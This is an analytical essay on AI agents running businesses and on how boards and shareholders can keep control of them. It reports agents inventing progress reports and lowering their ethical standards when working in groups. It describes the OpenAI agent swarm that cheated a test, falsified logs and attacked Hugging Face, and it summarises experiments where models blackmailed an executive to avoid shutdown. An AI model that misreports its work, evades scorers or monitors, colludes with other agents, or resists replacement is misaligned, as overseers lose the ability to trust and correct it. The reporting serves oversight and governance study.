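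Mona handled paperwork better than ordering for the kitchen. *Our AI started a cafe in Stockholm* (Willison, 2026) quotes Andon's account of Mona's first week of ordering, when it bought 120 eggs for a café without a stove. When the baristas said they couldn't cook the eggs, Mona suggested the high-speed oven, until they pointed out that the eggs would probably explode. Mona also tried to solve the problem of fresh tomatoes spoiling by ordering 22.5 kg of tinned tomatoes for sandwiches that needed fresh ones. The baristas put its stranger purchases on a shelf that customers could see and called it the Hall of Shame.

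UNB reported that the café had taken in more than $5,700 by early May. Less than $5,000 remained of its starting budget of more than $21,000. TBS Graduates' *AI manages Swedish café while humans still brew the coffee* cites these figures as a sign that Mona is struggling in a competitive market. It was too early to tell, because much of the money went on setup costs, and a new café with a human manager would also spend heavily before earning much.

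The human staff are a bigger complication. Mona's mistakes with food did little harm because the baristas noticed them straight away and had no reason to hide them. A mistake in the accounts or a permit application might go unnoticed for months. Daily Sabah's *Meet Mona* quotes an outside critic who warns that such mistakes can harm people, society and the environment if the organisation around the agent overlooks them. Andon calls the café a "controlled experiment" and has good reason to watch Mona more closely than an ordinary owner would.

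In 2025 the journalist Evan Ratliff staffed a start-up called HurumoAI with AI agents, including its executives, and described the results in *Wired* and on his podcast. The agents told him about work that had never happened, such as user testing. They also mismanaged a human intern.

Invented progress reports are a more serious failure than the café's 120 eggs because they are harder to detect. Anyone in the café could see the eggs, but Ratliff had to check for himself whether the reported work had been done. A board that meets every quarter and relies on its AI manager's figures could be misled for much longer, even if the agent didn't intend to deceive anyone.

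### Skyfall's "AI CEO"

In July 2026 Skyfall announced that it would buy a small online business for up to $1 million and put an AI in charge. BetaKit's *They helped pioneer deep learning in Canada* reported that the goal was to double the business's revenue. Skyfall gave itself six months to do this. In November it said that its system, Steve, was running three businesses that Skyfall had bought.

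Skyfall AI calls Steve the world's first AI CEO, although NetDragon gave a program that title in 2022. Steve consists of specialised agents and one agent that coordinates them. Before acting, it can use a coded model of the business to simulate the action's likely effects on customers, revenue and costs. Afterwards, it compares its forecast with what happened and revises the model.

Skyfall says that the first business multiplied its monthly revenue by 2.3 over the last quarter. The second had been declining for five years, and Skyfall says its revenue has now "stabilized". The third had been running on Steve for only a week. Stanciuc, using figures that Skyfall supplied before the launch, reports that the second business's revenue was still 3% below its level when Skyfall bought it. That is compatible with having stabilised, but weaker than a reader of the announcement might assume.

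Nobody seems to have published an independent check of these figures. Skyfall planned public dashboards showing each business's goals, decisions and results, but without identifying the business. An outsider could follow Steve's activity there but could not ask a customer about it or compare the revenue with filed accounts.

Even if the figures are accurate, they don't show how much of the growth Steve caused. The announcement reports revenue but not profit, and a company can raise revenue by spending more on advertising. Steve had been running the first two businesses for "over two months", so the quarter of growth may include some weeks before it took over. A neglected company might also grow because its new owner has money and takes an interest in it. Skyfall could test for this by buying several similar businesses and giving some to human managers.

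People also keep more authority than the title of CEO suggests. A set of rules determines whether Steve carries out a proposed action, carries it out and tells the owner, asks the owner first, or is blocked. An owner might, for example, let Steve refund up to $30 without asking. The owner also sets the goals and makes what Skyfall calls business-critical decisions. On the five-step scale for the vending machine chain, Steve falls between the second step, where a manager approves the software's decisions, and the third, where the software manages under a human board. Skyfall is nonetheless inviting founders to sell it companies that will run "100% autonomously".

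The boundary between Steve's decisions and the owner's could also move. Steve can rewrite its own code and instructions. It did so after two of its agents kept passing a website update back to each other, and the coordinating agent now settles such disputes. Skyfall says these changes must stay within the owner's limits, but Steve decides when to consult the owner using rules it has learned as well as rules the owner wrote. If the learned rules can let Steve do more without asking, the owner could lose some control without agreeing to it.

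### AI managers in ordinary companies

Established companies are giving AI individual parts of a manager's job. Amazon has tried software that reassigned workers in its warehouses, a decision supervisors normally make. Amazon is still not an AI-run company, because its executives decide what the warehouses are for and can withdraw the software, but a worker who is reassigned this way is, in that moment, managed by software.

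AI is also reaching the top of large companies. Bug repeats a report that Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, is developing an AI agent to help him do his job faster. This is thin evidence, and such an assistant would only be at the first step of the scale, where AI advises and a person decides. But a chief executive who gets information through an agent depends on what the agent selects.

Handing work to AI one function at a time may be a more common route to AI-run companies than buying a business and installing an AI chief executive. A company with thousands of employees can hand over scheduling one year and purchasing the next, and keep people who can do the work if the software fails. This gradual change would also be harder to study, because companies don't have to announce it or publish a score.

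### From one shop to a real company

These trials are tiny compared with the companies that raise the hardest questions about control. Mona manages one café, and Claudius had only a handful of machines at its largest. A chain of 300 vending machines would need someone to negotiate long leases, settle disputes with staff and decide whether to borrow. Each mistake would also be more expensive. The café's mistaken order of tinned tomatoes, repeated across 300 sites, would come to nearly seven tonnes.

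It is also hard to tell how much the humans contributed. Andon's staff regularly rescued their early vending agents, Mona's baristas told it what the kitchen could do, and Steve's owner approves the most important decisions. A better trial would record every human intervention, including informal ones, and estimate what would have happened without it. Profit alone does not distinguish an agent that needs help once a year from one that needs it every afternoon.

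Operators of the real businesses have reported pranks and bad luck, but no competitor determined to destroy them. Vending-Bench includes dishonest suppliers and rivals that start price wars, but they act within the known limits of a game and can't sue, poach staff or spend six months looking for a weakness in the agent. The *Wall Street Journal* kiosk suggests how badly an agent might do against people trying to exploit it, though a newer model might resist them better.

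None of these businesses has a long record either. A simulated year may contain thousands of decisions, but it gives a neglected supplier relationship or a bad investment little time to do damage. Skyfall had been running its two main businesses on Steve for only a few months when it announced its results. Most investors would want several years of accounts before trusting a human manager with a large company. An AI manager would be harder to judge this way, because its developer may replace the underlying model several times in those years.

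The trials could also make AI managers look worse than they are. Experimenters give agents unusual freedom because they want to see what goes wrong. An ordinary owner could restrict the agent to a set list of suppliers, cap every discount and forbid it to order food that the kitchen can't cook. With limits like these, current models could probably run many simple businesses tolerably well, as long as someone is available to handle exceptions.

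## Is an organisation harder to control than its members?

An organisation can be harder to control than its members, because its decisions also depend on how it combines their opinions and divides up their work. This matters for AI-run companies because some of the AI managers in recent trials, such as Skyfall's Steve, were each a group of agents. An owner could test every agent in such a group, find each one well behaved, and still be surprised by what they do together. Philosophers have studied how human organisations can surprise people in the same way.

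### Three directors and a soup machine

Group agency is the idea that some organised groups, such as companies and courts, have beliefs and goals of their own. The philosophers Christian List and Philip Pettit defend it partly with a puzzle about voting called the discursive dilemma.

Suppose the vending machine company has three directors, A, B and C, who agree to launch a hot soup machine only if it is both safe and profitable. A thinks it is both. B thinks it is safe but will lose money. C thinks it will make money but could scald children.

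| Director | Safe? | Profitable? | Launch? |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| B | Yes | No | No |
| C | No | Yes | No |
| Majority | Yes | Yes | No |

The directors reject the launch by two to one if they vote on it directly, but approve it if they vote on safety and profit separately and then follow their own rule. Their views are the same in both cases, so whoever chooses the procedure decides the result. Voting on the reasons can also reward dishonesty, because B could stop the launch by pretending to doubt the machine's safety.

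Suppose there is a third condition, that the machine must be legal, and each director doubts a different one of the three. Each condition still passes by two votes to one, so the company launches a machine that all three directors oppose. In *Group Agency and Artificial Intelligence*, List accepts that a group can in extreme cases hold a view that none of its members shares.

With three directors and the original two conditions, this conflict happens about 9% of the time if each director is equally likely to hold any of the four possible combinations of opinion. It can be much more common in a large vote. If each of 10,000 shareholders independently has a 60% chance of accepting each condition, about 60% will accept each one but only about 36% will accept both, so a conflict is almost certain. Real shareholders read the same reports and influence one another, so these figures are only illustrative.

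List takes such results to show that a group's attitudes are not simply its members' attitudes added up. *What Precedent Reveals About Group Agency* disputes this. It reports an empirical test of the dilemma and concludes that the dilemma reveals a problem with majority voting, which people should not expect to be as consistent as a single person. On that view, the lesson is about designing institutions and does not require a belief in group minds. Both views lead to much the same practical advice, which is that anyone who wants to predict or change a company's decisions needs to know its procedures as well as its directors' opinions.

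### Are corporations already artificial agents?

Some people think humans have been living with powerful artificial agents for centuries, in the form of corporations. In *An existing, ecologically-successful genus of collectively intelligent artificial creatures*, the computer scientist Benjamin Kuipers (2012) points out that a corporation is an artificial entity that solves problems and decides how to achieve its goals, so it fits a leading AI textbook's definition of an intelligent agent. The science-fiction writers Ted Chiang and Charles Stross have made similar comparisons, and Stross calls corporations slow AIs.

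According to List, an agent has some representation of how things are, some goal for how they should be, and the ability to act on both. The vending company seems to meet these conditions. Its stock records represent how many bottles are in each machine, its budget sets a profit target, and it uses both to decide when to order more water. List concludes that a group agent is a special case of AI that runs on social "hardware" instead of electronics. *Can AI systems have free will?* (2026) similarly treats group agents and AI systems as two examples of one phenomenon.

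List's evidence is that economists and political scientists explain the behaviour of firms and states by treating them as agents, and have no good alternative. He thinks this provisionally justifies believing that firms and states really are agents. *A three-dimensional typology of agency for advanced AI systems* (2026) records an opposing view, that a collective has only the combined agency of its members. The success of these explanations is also fairly weak evidence that a company's goals are its own. The vending company may pursue profit so predictably because its shareholders want dividends and can replace directors who don't deliver them.

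*From Slaves to Synths?* (2026) makes the related objection that corporations are groups of people, and that their decisions can ultimately be traced to human agents and shareholders. But tracing a decision does not always identify someone who could have prevented the harm. List discusses the *Herald of Free Enterprise*, a ferry that sank in the English Channel in 1987, killing almost 200 people. An inquiry found sloppiness throughout the ferry company, but the legal proceedings that followed never assigned individuals as much responsibility as the harm seemed to call for. Replacing one careless employee may do little to make such a company safer.

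Even so, the people in a company give outsiders some control over it. A technician who thinks the soup machine is dangerous can refuse to install it or send the test results to a newspaper, and the threat of prosecution may persuade a colleague to do the same. List himself says that a group agent can't act unless some of its members act, whereas an AI system may need little or no human input once it is running. An AI-run company could therefore have a corporation's goals and procedures without employees who might refuse to carry them out or report them to outsiders.

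Corporations are also slow. Signing contracts and designing and installing the soup machine would take months, and a city inspector could step in at any point. AI agents can make a long series of decisions before an inspector has arranged a visit.

List would let powerful organisations operate only if they are fit to bear responsibility, meaning they can make moral judgements, have the information they need and control their choices. Many companies have compliance departments and ethics committees for roughly this purpose. He proposes a similar rule for AI in high-stakes settings, unless a legal representative takes on full responsibility. *Autonomous Artificial Intelligence and Liability*, a reply to List, objects that requiring moral AI is too onerous, because it is technically difficult and there are other ways to check an AI system's quality.

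List leaves open the possibility that a company responds to moral reasons only because its employees do. If so, one might hope that an organisation of well-behaved AI agents would also behave well.

### Organisations made of AI agents

Shen, Zhu and colleagues (2026), most of them at Anthropic, report the best direct test of that hope in *AI Organizations can be more effective but less aligned than individual agents*. They gave the same tasks to single agents and to groups of agents built on the same model. The agents in each group had different roles, communicated with one another and worked towards a common goal.

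Ten of the twelve tasks asked for business advice. The researchers based them on cases in which American federal agencies had taken action against companies. In one task, a client wanted to increase a regional bank's market share and profits. The lender Countrywide had done this through discriminatory lending. A group of agents acting as managers, specialists and interns wrote the proposal by emailing one another. The single agent had to simulate a discussion among the same roles before writing its proposal, which makes the comparison fairer.

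The other two tasks involved writing software. One was a program to recommend news articles that would attract many views, and the researchers made false stories attract more views than true ones. The other was a program to decide which intensive-care patients to treat for sepsis, and treating a patient cost eight times as much as discharging them.

An AI grader scored the business advice for commercial value and for how closely it followed the published constitution that Anthropic uses to train its Claude models. For the software, the researchers measured costs or views, the share of false articles and the number of missed sepsis cases. The table shows how much higher or lower the groups scored than single agents, on a scale from 0 to 1.

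| Task | Business, Opus 4.1 | Ethics, Opus 4.1 | Business, Opus 4.5 | Ethics, Opus 4.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Business advice | +0.550 | −0.483 | +0.062 | −0.045 |
| News recommendations | +0.087 | −0.142 | +0.098 | −0.142 |
| Sepsis treatment | +0.163 | −0.154 | +0.013 | −0.007 |

With Claude Opus 4.1, groups did better for the client and worse on ethics in all three settings. Single agents refused more often, and a refusal earned a perfect ethics score, but this explains only about 22% of the ethics gap in the business advice. Human raters also judged the groups' proposals less ethical, with an average score of 0.38 against 0.72 for single agents. The raters were crowdworkers, not ethicists, and their scores agreed only moderately with the AI grader's, but their ratings still make it less likely that the difference is an artefact of the AI grading.

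Shen and colleagues traced the gap to the way the groups divided their work. An agent that only had to prepare financial projections didn't consider whether the plan would hurt anyone, whereas a single agent doing all the work could see the whole plan. When some agents raised ethical concerns, the others ignored their emails and then stopped including those agents. When an agent refused to help, the others carried on without it.

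Reviewers did not help much either. They tended to run the existing tests and approve the work, much as an overloaded manager approves the vending software's decisions in batches. In one run of the news task, an agent asked another to approve a strategy that maximised misinformation. The second agent approved it, even though it had already built a more balanced system.

The gap changed little when the researchers tried 90 arrangements of 3 to 16 agents, including hierarchies and flat structures. Changing the model mattered more. With Opus 4.5, the gap almost disappeared in the business advice and the sepsis task but remained the same size in the news task. Claude Sonnet 4 showed large gaps, while OpenAI's GPT-4.1 scored poorly on ethics both alone and in groups. A team of GPT-5-mini agents was less effective than a single one because the agents had trouble sending emails in the right format.

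So groups of agents do not always behave worse than their members, and better training may remove much of the problem. Anthropic has released several models since Opus 4.5, so the numbers may be out of date. The researchers also chose tasks in which profit and ethics conflict, and the gap might not appear in routine work such as restocking. But in the news task, Opus 4.5 behaved better than Opus 4.1 both alone and in a group, yet the gap between the group and the single agent was as large as before. Anyone who buys agents based on their individual test results could therefore underestimate how badly they will behave as a group.

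### The attack on Hugging Face

In July 2026, a much larger group of agents organised itself without anyone asking it to. OpenAI was testing tens of thousands of agents on tasks that required exploiting software flaws. It intended each agent to work alone, but some found a way to exchange messages through a shared system. Many then took part in an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets.

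METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) is the most detailed outside account. Two METR employees and a researcher from Redwood Research spent six days at OpenAI examining the messages and about 1,300 records of the agents' actions and reasoning. They found that roughly 1,200 agents sent more than 70,000 messages and files between 8 and 13 July, and that about 700 joined the attack. About 95% of the agents involved were copies of an internal research model that OpenAI did not intend to release. The rest were GPT-5.6 Sol, which was already on sale.

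The test's creators estimate that 30–40% of its tasks are impossible to solve in the intended way, and agents given these tasks looked for ways to cheat. Within hours of finding one another, they had worked out how to produce the answers the test required. But they believed an automated scorer would read their records and reject answers obtained improperly. They attacked Hugging Face mainly to look for information about how the scorer worked.

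METR understands that OpenAI had never switched on such a check. The agents could have submitted their answers and received full marks, so they did not need the attack even to cheat. The agents corrected some of one another's mistakes, including bad forecasts, but this mistake lasted for days and guided the work of hundreds of agents.

The group soon resembled a company. One agent acted as a manager and issued about 10% of all assignments while it was active. The agents that received these assignments often passed parts of the work to others. The group introduced rules for claiming tasks, putting work on hold and vetoing plans. After one agent accidentally impersonated another, some began signing their messages cryptographically.

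These rules sometimes gave the other agents little say. One agent announced a risky step, allowed about 40 seconds for a veto and went ahead when none arrived. The vending company's directors could easily miss such a short chance to object.

Some agents gave up their chance of passing the test so that others could learn from the result. Recruiters looked for agents with little computing budget left and pressed them to volunteer for experiments that would probably end their run. One agent was told to proceed only if it accepted "permadeath". An owner who expects each agent to protect its own score would not anticipate this.

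Of 533 agents that had been active on the message board for at least four hours before the attack began, more than 90% quickly joined in. Agents often noted in their reasoning that the attack was outside their task, and some questioned whether it was ethical. Refusals were rare, but METR describes one agent that recognised the activity as malicious and stayed out. Another agent asked the group's permission to email a researcher for access to data, and ethical concerns stopped the plan. The group therefore occasionally restrained its members, but it usually encouraged them.

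The agents might have behaved badly alone too. Many were already trying to cheat when they found the message board, and there was no matching set of isolated agents for comparison. Working as a group clearly made them more capable. METR believes that together they reached milestones that even a very long-running agent of similar ability probably could not have reached alone. One OpenAI researcher suggested that training agents to collaborate in other settings might have made them so willing to help, but METR did not investigate this.

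Working as a group also made the agents easier to investigate, because they had to communicate and their messages showed who had proposed what and who had followed. The record was imperfect, since about 7% of the agents in METR's dataset had falsified parts of their own activity logs, though only in small tests that METR could spot. A group with a few central managers may also be easier to stop. Activity fell sharply after all eleven of the attack's most important coordinators stopped running early on 12 July. But many other agents stopped at the same time, for reasons METR could not establish, so losing the coordinators may not have been decisive.

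METR's account also has limits. OpenAI could remove non-public information from the report, although METR says that nothing else important to the conclusions was removed, except where the report notes it. The investigators had far too much material to read themselves, so they gave most of the analysis to GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models that had taken part in the attack. They caught it making errors and often describing the agents' conduct too charitably.

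### Governing groups of agents

The agents that attacked Hugging Face all ran inside one company. Agents that work for different owners can also act together, as the price cartels in Vending-Bench showed. Training each model to behave well may therefore not be enough, and two recent proposals would add controls around the whole group.

*Institutional AI* (2026) proposes a "governance graph", a public set of rules kept outside the agents. The graph records each agent's current status and how it can change. Software called a governance engine monitors the agents, enforces the consequences and logs every event. Supervisors can look up how many violations an agent has committed and which sanctions it has received.

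At the vending company, for example, a purchasing agent might start with permission to sign contracts worth up to $5,000. If it lied to a supplier, the engine could change the agent's status so that a person had to approve every order. The rules would stay in force when the developer replaced the underlying model, and a regulator could inspect them without seeing the developer's proprietary software.

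The engine would still have to recognise a violation. Shen and colleagues found that adding reviewers was not enough to close the ethics gap, partly because reviewers approved work they should have questioned. The agents in the Hugging Face attack put much of their effort into deceiving a scorer that wasn't there, and a real governance engine would be an obvious target for such deception. Sanctions on individual agents may also be a weak deterrent when some agents will sacrifice their own results for the group. It would be safer if the engine could cut off communication or shut down the whole group.

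*Distributional AGI Safety*, by Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues at Google DeepMind (2025), argues that artificial general intelligence (AGI) might first appear as a "patchwork" of agents that have complementary skills but are not generally intelligent on their own. If so, tests of individual models could miss it. The Hugging Face incident fell well short of AGI, but it makes the idea more plausible because agents with separate tasks combined their skills without a human planning it.

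Tomašev and colleagues propose that agents trade with one another in virtual "sandbox economies" that are wholly or partly sealed off from the real economy. Market rules would govern the transactions, and auditing, reputation systems and oversight would limit the risks that agents create collectively. A reputation system needs agents to have identities that others can't use. The agents on the message board ran into the problem of borrowed identities within five days, and by the end of 13 July at least 19 of them had posted keys for verifying their messages.

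The sandbox also has to keep the agents in. OpenAI tried to isolate its agents completely, but they got out through a tool they needed for ordinary work. A vending company could seal its agents off completely only for testing, because in normal operation they have to pay real suppliers. In a partly sealed economy, somebody has to decide which messages and payments can cross the boundary. If the agents produce tens of thousands of messages in a week, that person will have to rely on other software to read them.

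## What do directors owe shareholders when an AI decides, and can shareholders still control it?

Directors owe shareholders the same duties whether a person or an AI makes the company's decisions. Because a court cannot ask whether software was loyal, it would instead examine how the directors chose the software, what they told it to do and whether they tried to supervise it. In Delaware, directors can delegate almost any task, but they must themselves make sure that the board has some way of overseeing the company.

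### How courts judge directors

The duty of care mostly concerns how directors make decisions. Under the business judgment rule, courts leave informed, disinterested and honest decisions alone, but directors lose this protection if they are grossly careless. In *Smith v. Van Gorkom* (1985), the Delaware Supreme Court held that Trans Union's directors were grossly careless because they approved the company's sale at a two-hour meeting without reading the agreement. Delaware's legislature responded by letting companies excuse their directors from paying damages for carelessness, but not for disloyalty or bad faith.

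Directors can also do harm by not acting. H2O's *Marchand v. Barnhill (Del. 2019)*, a page in an online law casebook, explains that the business judgment rule doesn't cover omissions. Directors who never looked at a problem made no judgment for the court to respect. But Delaware law is lenient with them too, holding them liable only if they knew they were not doing their job.

This oversight duty comes from *Caremark* (1996), in which the judge, Chancellor Allen, wrote that a board must satisfy itself that the company's reporting systems will bring it timely and accurate information. Under *Stone v. Ritter* (2006), directors breach the duty if they fail to set up any reporting system or controls, or if they set them up and consciously ignore them. Either failure counts as disloyalty, so the company can't excuse it.

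Allen called this possibly the hardest theory in corporate law to win a judgment on, and for a long time Delaware's courts dismissed every such claim. That changed after Blue Bell Creameries sold ice cream contaminated with listeria. Three people died, and the company recalled all its products. A shareholder sued, alleging that managers knew of the growing problem and didn't tell the board. The board had no food safety committee and did not discuss food safety at its regular meetings.

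A lower court dismissed the claim. Blue Bell had a sanitation manual, outside testing for contamination and regular reports to the board on operations, so the judge thought the shareholder was really complaining that the controls had not worked. The Delaware Supreme Court reversed that decision in 2019, in *Marchand v. Barnhill*. According to JD Supra's summary of the ruling, nominal compliance with federal food safety rules did not show that the board itself was monitoring anything. Directors have wide discretion in how they design a monitoring system, but they must at least try to have one. The court allowed the lawsuit to proceed and did not decide whether the directors were liable.

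### Following an AI, letting it act, and refusing it

Suppose the vending machine company's AI recommends ten-year leases at 40 railway stations. The directors read the forecast, ask what would happen if passenger numbers fell, and approve. The business judgment rule protects them even if every site loses money. If they instead approve within a minute because the software has usually been right, they look more like the directors of Trans Union.

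Delaware's statute also protects directors who rely in good faith on officers' reports or on experts chosen with reasonable care. It describes these advisers as persons, so it is unclear whether the protection covers advice that comes directly from software. A cautious board could have an officer check the software's advice, present it and answer questions about it.

If the board lets the AI sign leases and manage the machines by itself, the choice to delegate is a business judgment, but the directors still have a duty of oversight. Armour and Eidenmueller argue that directors can perform this duty only if they understand the main issues in how the company uses AI, including what data the AI relies on and how its success is measured.

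For example, the company might use software to detect spoiled sandwiches. Suppose 15 batches are spoiled and the software flags ten of them, with no false alarms. Its precision is 100%, because every alert is correct, but its recall is only 67%, because it misses a third of the spoiled batches. A board that heard only about the accuracy of the alerts would not know that five spoiled batches had reached customers.

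A law firm's memo, *Delaware Supreme Court Finds Directors May have Breached Caremark Duties* (2019), treats the Blue Bell ruling as a warning that directors may breach their duty if they leave compliance entirely to management. Leaving compliance entirely to software should be no safer for them. If the vending company's directors see refrigerator temperatures only when the managing AI reports them, they are in roughly the same position as Blue Bell's board. They could show that they had tried to monitor food safety by arranging a separate feed of temperature readings, discussing food safety at every meeting and giving the drivers a way to contact a director.

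But the law requires directors to make only an honest attempt at oversight. A board that bought a second AI to watch the first would probably have done enough, even if the second AI missed the spoiled sandwiches. Armour and Eidenmueller think this duty does little to make directors take compliance seriously. It may also put well-informed directors at greater legal risk than confused ones, because a director has to understand a warning to knowingly ignore it.

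The business judgment rule also protects directors who consider the evidence and then reject an AI that would clearly manage the chain better than its human manager. If they never considered the evidence, a shareholder suing them would have to show bad faith. Directors therefore have no general duty to adopt better software, though a board that kept rejecting safety software after repeated outbreaks would be harder to defend.

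### Would competition remove human directors?

Armour and Eidenmueller argue that once algorithms manage companies better than people do, it will be inefficient to keep using people. Even without intervention by the courts, they think competitive pressure to maximise profits will eventually force businesses to operate without human decision-makers, including directors, wherever the law permits.

The argument that competition will remove people from companies is stronger for managers than for directors. If the 300 vending machines each take $15,000 a year, the company has sales of $4.5 million. Three directors paid $10,000 each would cost less than 1% of that, and a board that meets every quarter would not slow daily pricing decisions. Competition would first remove people from decisions that are frequent and urgent. A rival without a board would have a real advantage only when a few days'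 delay was expensive, for instance in bidding for a bankrupt competitor's sites. However, managers have some say over whether the company replaces them, and a company with few competitors can keep an inefficient one for years.

Armour and Eidenmueller may have been too cautious about what AI could do. They wrote in 2020 that the AI of the time would not replace top managers, because strategic questions are rare and specific to each company, which leaves too little data to train on. Today's models can run a simulated business without training on its records, so the lack of company data is less of an obstacle. However, nobody has shown that these models make good strategic decisions for large companies.

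Armour and Eidenmueller think that if AI takes over running companies, goal-setting will replace loyalty as the central problem of corporate law, because an algorithm pursues the goal it has. The hard questions will be which goal to give it, over what period to measure success, and what to do when goals conflict. German law requires a company's management board to act in the company's best interests, which leaves the managers a lot of discretion, but software might need much more exact instructions.

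An AI that does exactly what the directors ask can make different decisions depending on the period over which they tell it to maximise profit. Servicing all 300 vending machines costs $200 each, or $60,000. If the company skips the service, 30 machines will break down next year and cost $5,000 each to replace, or $150,000. An AI told to maximise this year's profit skips the service and saves $60,000, while one told to maximise profit over two years pays for it and leaves the company $90,000 better off.

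Armour and Eidenmueller also warn of "dashboard myopia", the habit of managing whatever is easy to measure. Dashboards show sales and share prices but usually omit long-term risks and harm to outsiders. An AI that optimises those figures could neglect what is omitted more thoroughly than a distracted human would.

### The tech nirvana fallacy

Enriques and Zetzsche (2019), in *Corporate Technologies and the Tech Nirvana Fallacy*, reject the prediction that technology will make boards obsolete. They think people who make it compare a perfect, imaginary machine with real, fallible humans. They accept that software need only be better than human directors, not perfect. But they expect conflicts of interest to survive automation because a person still chooses the software, and the main question for them is whether that person has one.

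Executive pay is their clearest example. Some executives used to increase the value of their share options by backdating them, which meant putting false data into a legitimate formula. An executive who controls the company's software could instead have the formula coded so that correct data produces the desired bonus, which would be harder to detect. Software suppliers also have a reason to build products that please the people who choose them. If managers buy the system that monitors them, it will probably reflect their interests.

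Enriques and Zetzsche fear that executives could control directors without the directors suspecting it. Experienced directors know to doubt figures that a chief executive has selected, but they may be less suspicious of the same figures when they come from a machine that seems objective.

Their account of what software can't do has proved less accurate. They described algorithms that give yes-or-no answers, and expected people to keep doing any work that requires complex dealings with others for a long time. By 2026, AI agents had hired café staff and bargained with suppliers, though not always honestly. Regaining trust after a scandal is a better example of work that may still need a person. After some of its bankers bribed officials to win business from 1MDB, a Malaysian state fund from which at least $4 billion disappeared, the investment bank Goldman Sachs had to persuade regulators and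 the public that it had changed. An AI could write the apology, but regulators would probably still want to question someone who could be punished.

The two sides agree more than their conclusions suggest. Armour and Eidenmueller concede that the costs of conflicts between managers and owners may change form rather than disappear, and that managers could use AI to entrench themselves. Choosing a goal for an AI can itself be disloyal. Suppose the vending company's chief executive is about to retire on a bonus tied to this year's profit, and tells the AI to maximise this year's profit. When the AI skips the $60,000 service, it is following its instructions, but the chief executive was disloyal to the shareholders in choosing that goal.

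### Why nobody can finish writing the goal

Even a careful board is unlikely to solve this problem by writing a complete goal for the AI. *Incomplete Contracting and AI Alignment*, a 2018 paper by Dylan Hadfield-Menell and Gillian Hadfield that Enriques and Zetzsche cite, compares this task to writing a contract. Economists have long known that contracts are incomplete, because the parties cannot foresee every event and writing a clause for each one would cost too much. People who specify an AI's goal face the same difficulty. Courts, customs and common sense help fill gaps in human contracts, and an AI needs a comparable way to work out what its instructions left unsaid.

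Gaps in a goal can do more damage when the AI is capable. *Governing AI Agents* (Kolt, 2026) quotes the computer scientist Stuart Russell's warning that an AI may push whatever its objective omits to an extreme value. If the vending company's directors ask for the highest profit consistent with good customer reviews, their goal omits people who cannot leave a review. The AI might then move machines out of the children's ward, where sales are low and nobody complains online, an opportunity that a weaker system might never notice.

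Enriques and Zetzsche say that corporate arrangements are deliberately incomplete. A company needs to adapt, so its owners leave many decisions open and rely on the board to make them as events unfold. On this view, goal-setting is a continuing job, not something the founders do once. The directors could review what the AI did each quarter, find the moved machines and add a constraint.

Current language models weaken part of this argument, because they can often infer what an instruction leaves out. A model trained on a lot of text about hospitals can probably infer that sick children matter. This helps only if the model acts on that inference, and the lying and price-fixing in Vending-Bench suggest that an instruction to make money can override a lot of common sense. Relying on the model to fill gaps also moves discretion from the directors to the model, so someone still has to check whether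 it filled them as the shareholders would have wanted.

### Information, discretion and loyalty

Kolt analyses AI agents using the economics of the principal–agent problem and the common law of agency, which covers people who act on someone else's behalf. A human agent must tell the principal about important facts. This rule is hard to apply to an AI because researchers cannot reliably establish what a model knows or whether it reports that knowledge accurately. The owner of an AI-run company may be unable to judge the system's skill before using it, or the quality of its work afterwards, as HurumoAI's invented progress reports showed.

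Discretion is another problem. Kolt discusses an instruction to turn $100,000 into $1 million on a retail website within a few months, which doesn't specify what the agent may sell, whom it may target or how it may advertise. Agency law expects agents to interpret such instructions reasonably and sometimes to ask for clarification. Developers could build agents that are uncertain about their owner's goals and therefore ask more often. But answering questions takes time the owner hoped to save, so a busy owner will be tempted to turn them off.

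Loyalty may be the most awkward of the three for shareholders. Kolt finds only limited, though growing, evidence that AI agents pursue interests of their own. But for-profit companies build the best agents, and an agent may serve its developer's interests over its user's. Suppose the vending company's AI recommends spending more on its developer's other products. A human director who owned shares in the supplier would have to disclose them before voting. The AI has no shares to disclose, and it may not be able to tell whether its training has biased it towards its developer.

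Agents can also appoint other agents. Kolt asks whether these subagents should report only to the AI that created them or also to the human at the top. In a company run by a system like Skyfall's Steve, subagents that also report to the owner could reveal a problem that the coordinating agent leaves out of its own reports.

Principals usually deal with such problems through incentives, monitoring and enforcement. Kolt doubts that these will work well on AI systems that operate at great speed and scale and make decisions people cannot interpret. A board can give a human chief executive shares or threaten to dismiss them, but it is not clear that either would influence an AI.

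### Models threatened with replacement

An experiment published in June 2025 suggested that threatening to dismiss an AI could make it behave worse. In *Agentic Misalignment*, Lynch, Wright, Larson and colleagues, working with Anthropic, tested 16 models from several developers in simulated companies. Each model had a harmless business goal and could read the company's emails and send its own. In the best-known scenario, the model learned from the emails that an executive was having an affair and planned to shut it down that afternoon.

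Many of the models threatened to reveal the affair unless he cancelled the shutdown. Claude Opus 4 and Gemini 2.5 Flash did so in 96% of runs, GPT-4.1 and Grok 3 Beta in 80%, and DeepSeek-R1 in 79%. In another scenario, models leaked confidential documents to a competitor whose aims matched their assigned goal. Some misbehaved when the company's new strategy conflicted with that goal, even if they faced no threat of replacement. Telling the models not to do such things reduced the harmful behaviour but did not eliminate it.

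Critics objected that the scenarios were contrived, and the researchers largely agreed. They had placed the compromising email where the model would find it and left it few other ways to protect its goal. They knew of no such case in real use. Some models may also have treated the exercise as fiction. But Opus 4 blackmailed the executive in 55.1% of the runs where it wrote that the scenario was real, against 6.5% of those where it wrote that it was a test. This difference makes it harder to dismiss the blackmail as play-acting, though it does not prove that the model believed what it wrote.

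These results no longer describe how current models behave. Anthropic reported in *Teaching Claude Why* (2026) that every Claude model since Haiku 4.5, released in October 2025, had scored perfectly on this test. That is real progress, although developers can train models to pass a well-known test, and newer models may recognise it. In the attack on Hugging Face, some agents gave up their own runs to help the group, so a board that worried only about an AI protecting itself would have looked for the wrong warning signs.

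The 2025 tests still give directors a reason to keep the power to replace an AI manager out of that manager's reach. The vending company could have someone outside the system hold the passwords and the bank mandate, and keep any discussion of a replacement off the company email.

### Can shareholders still use their rights?

Shareholders can vote, inspect certain records, sue and sell their shares. A single owner, such as the food distributor with its vending subsidiary, can also change the AI's instructions. In a company with thousands of shareholders, they depend on others for the information they need to use each of these rights.

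The Blue Bell case shows how much work a lawsuit takes. The shareholder first used a legal right to request the company's books and records. He then had to convince the court that the board could not fairly decide whether to sue the managers. The lower court found that he had cast doubt on directors holding only seven of the board's 15 votes, one short of what he needed. The Supreme Court added a retired finance director to the count because of his 28 years at the company and his close ties to the family that ran it.

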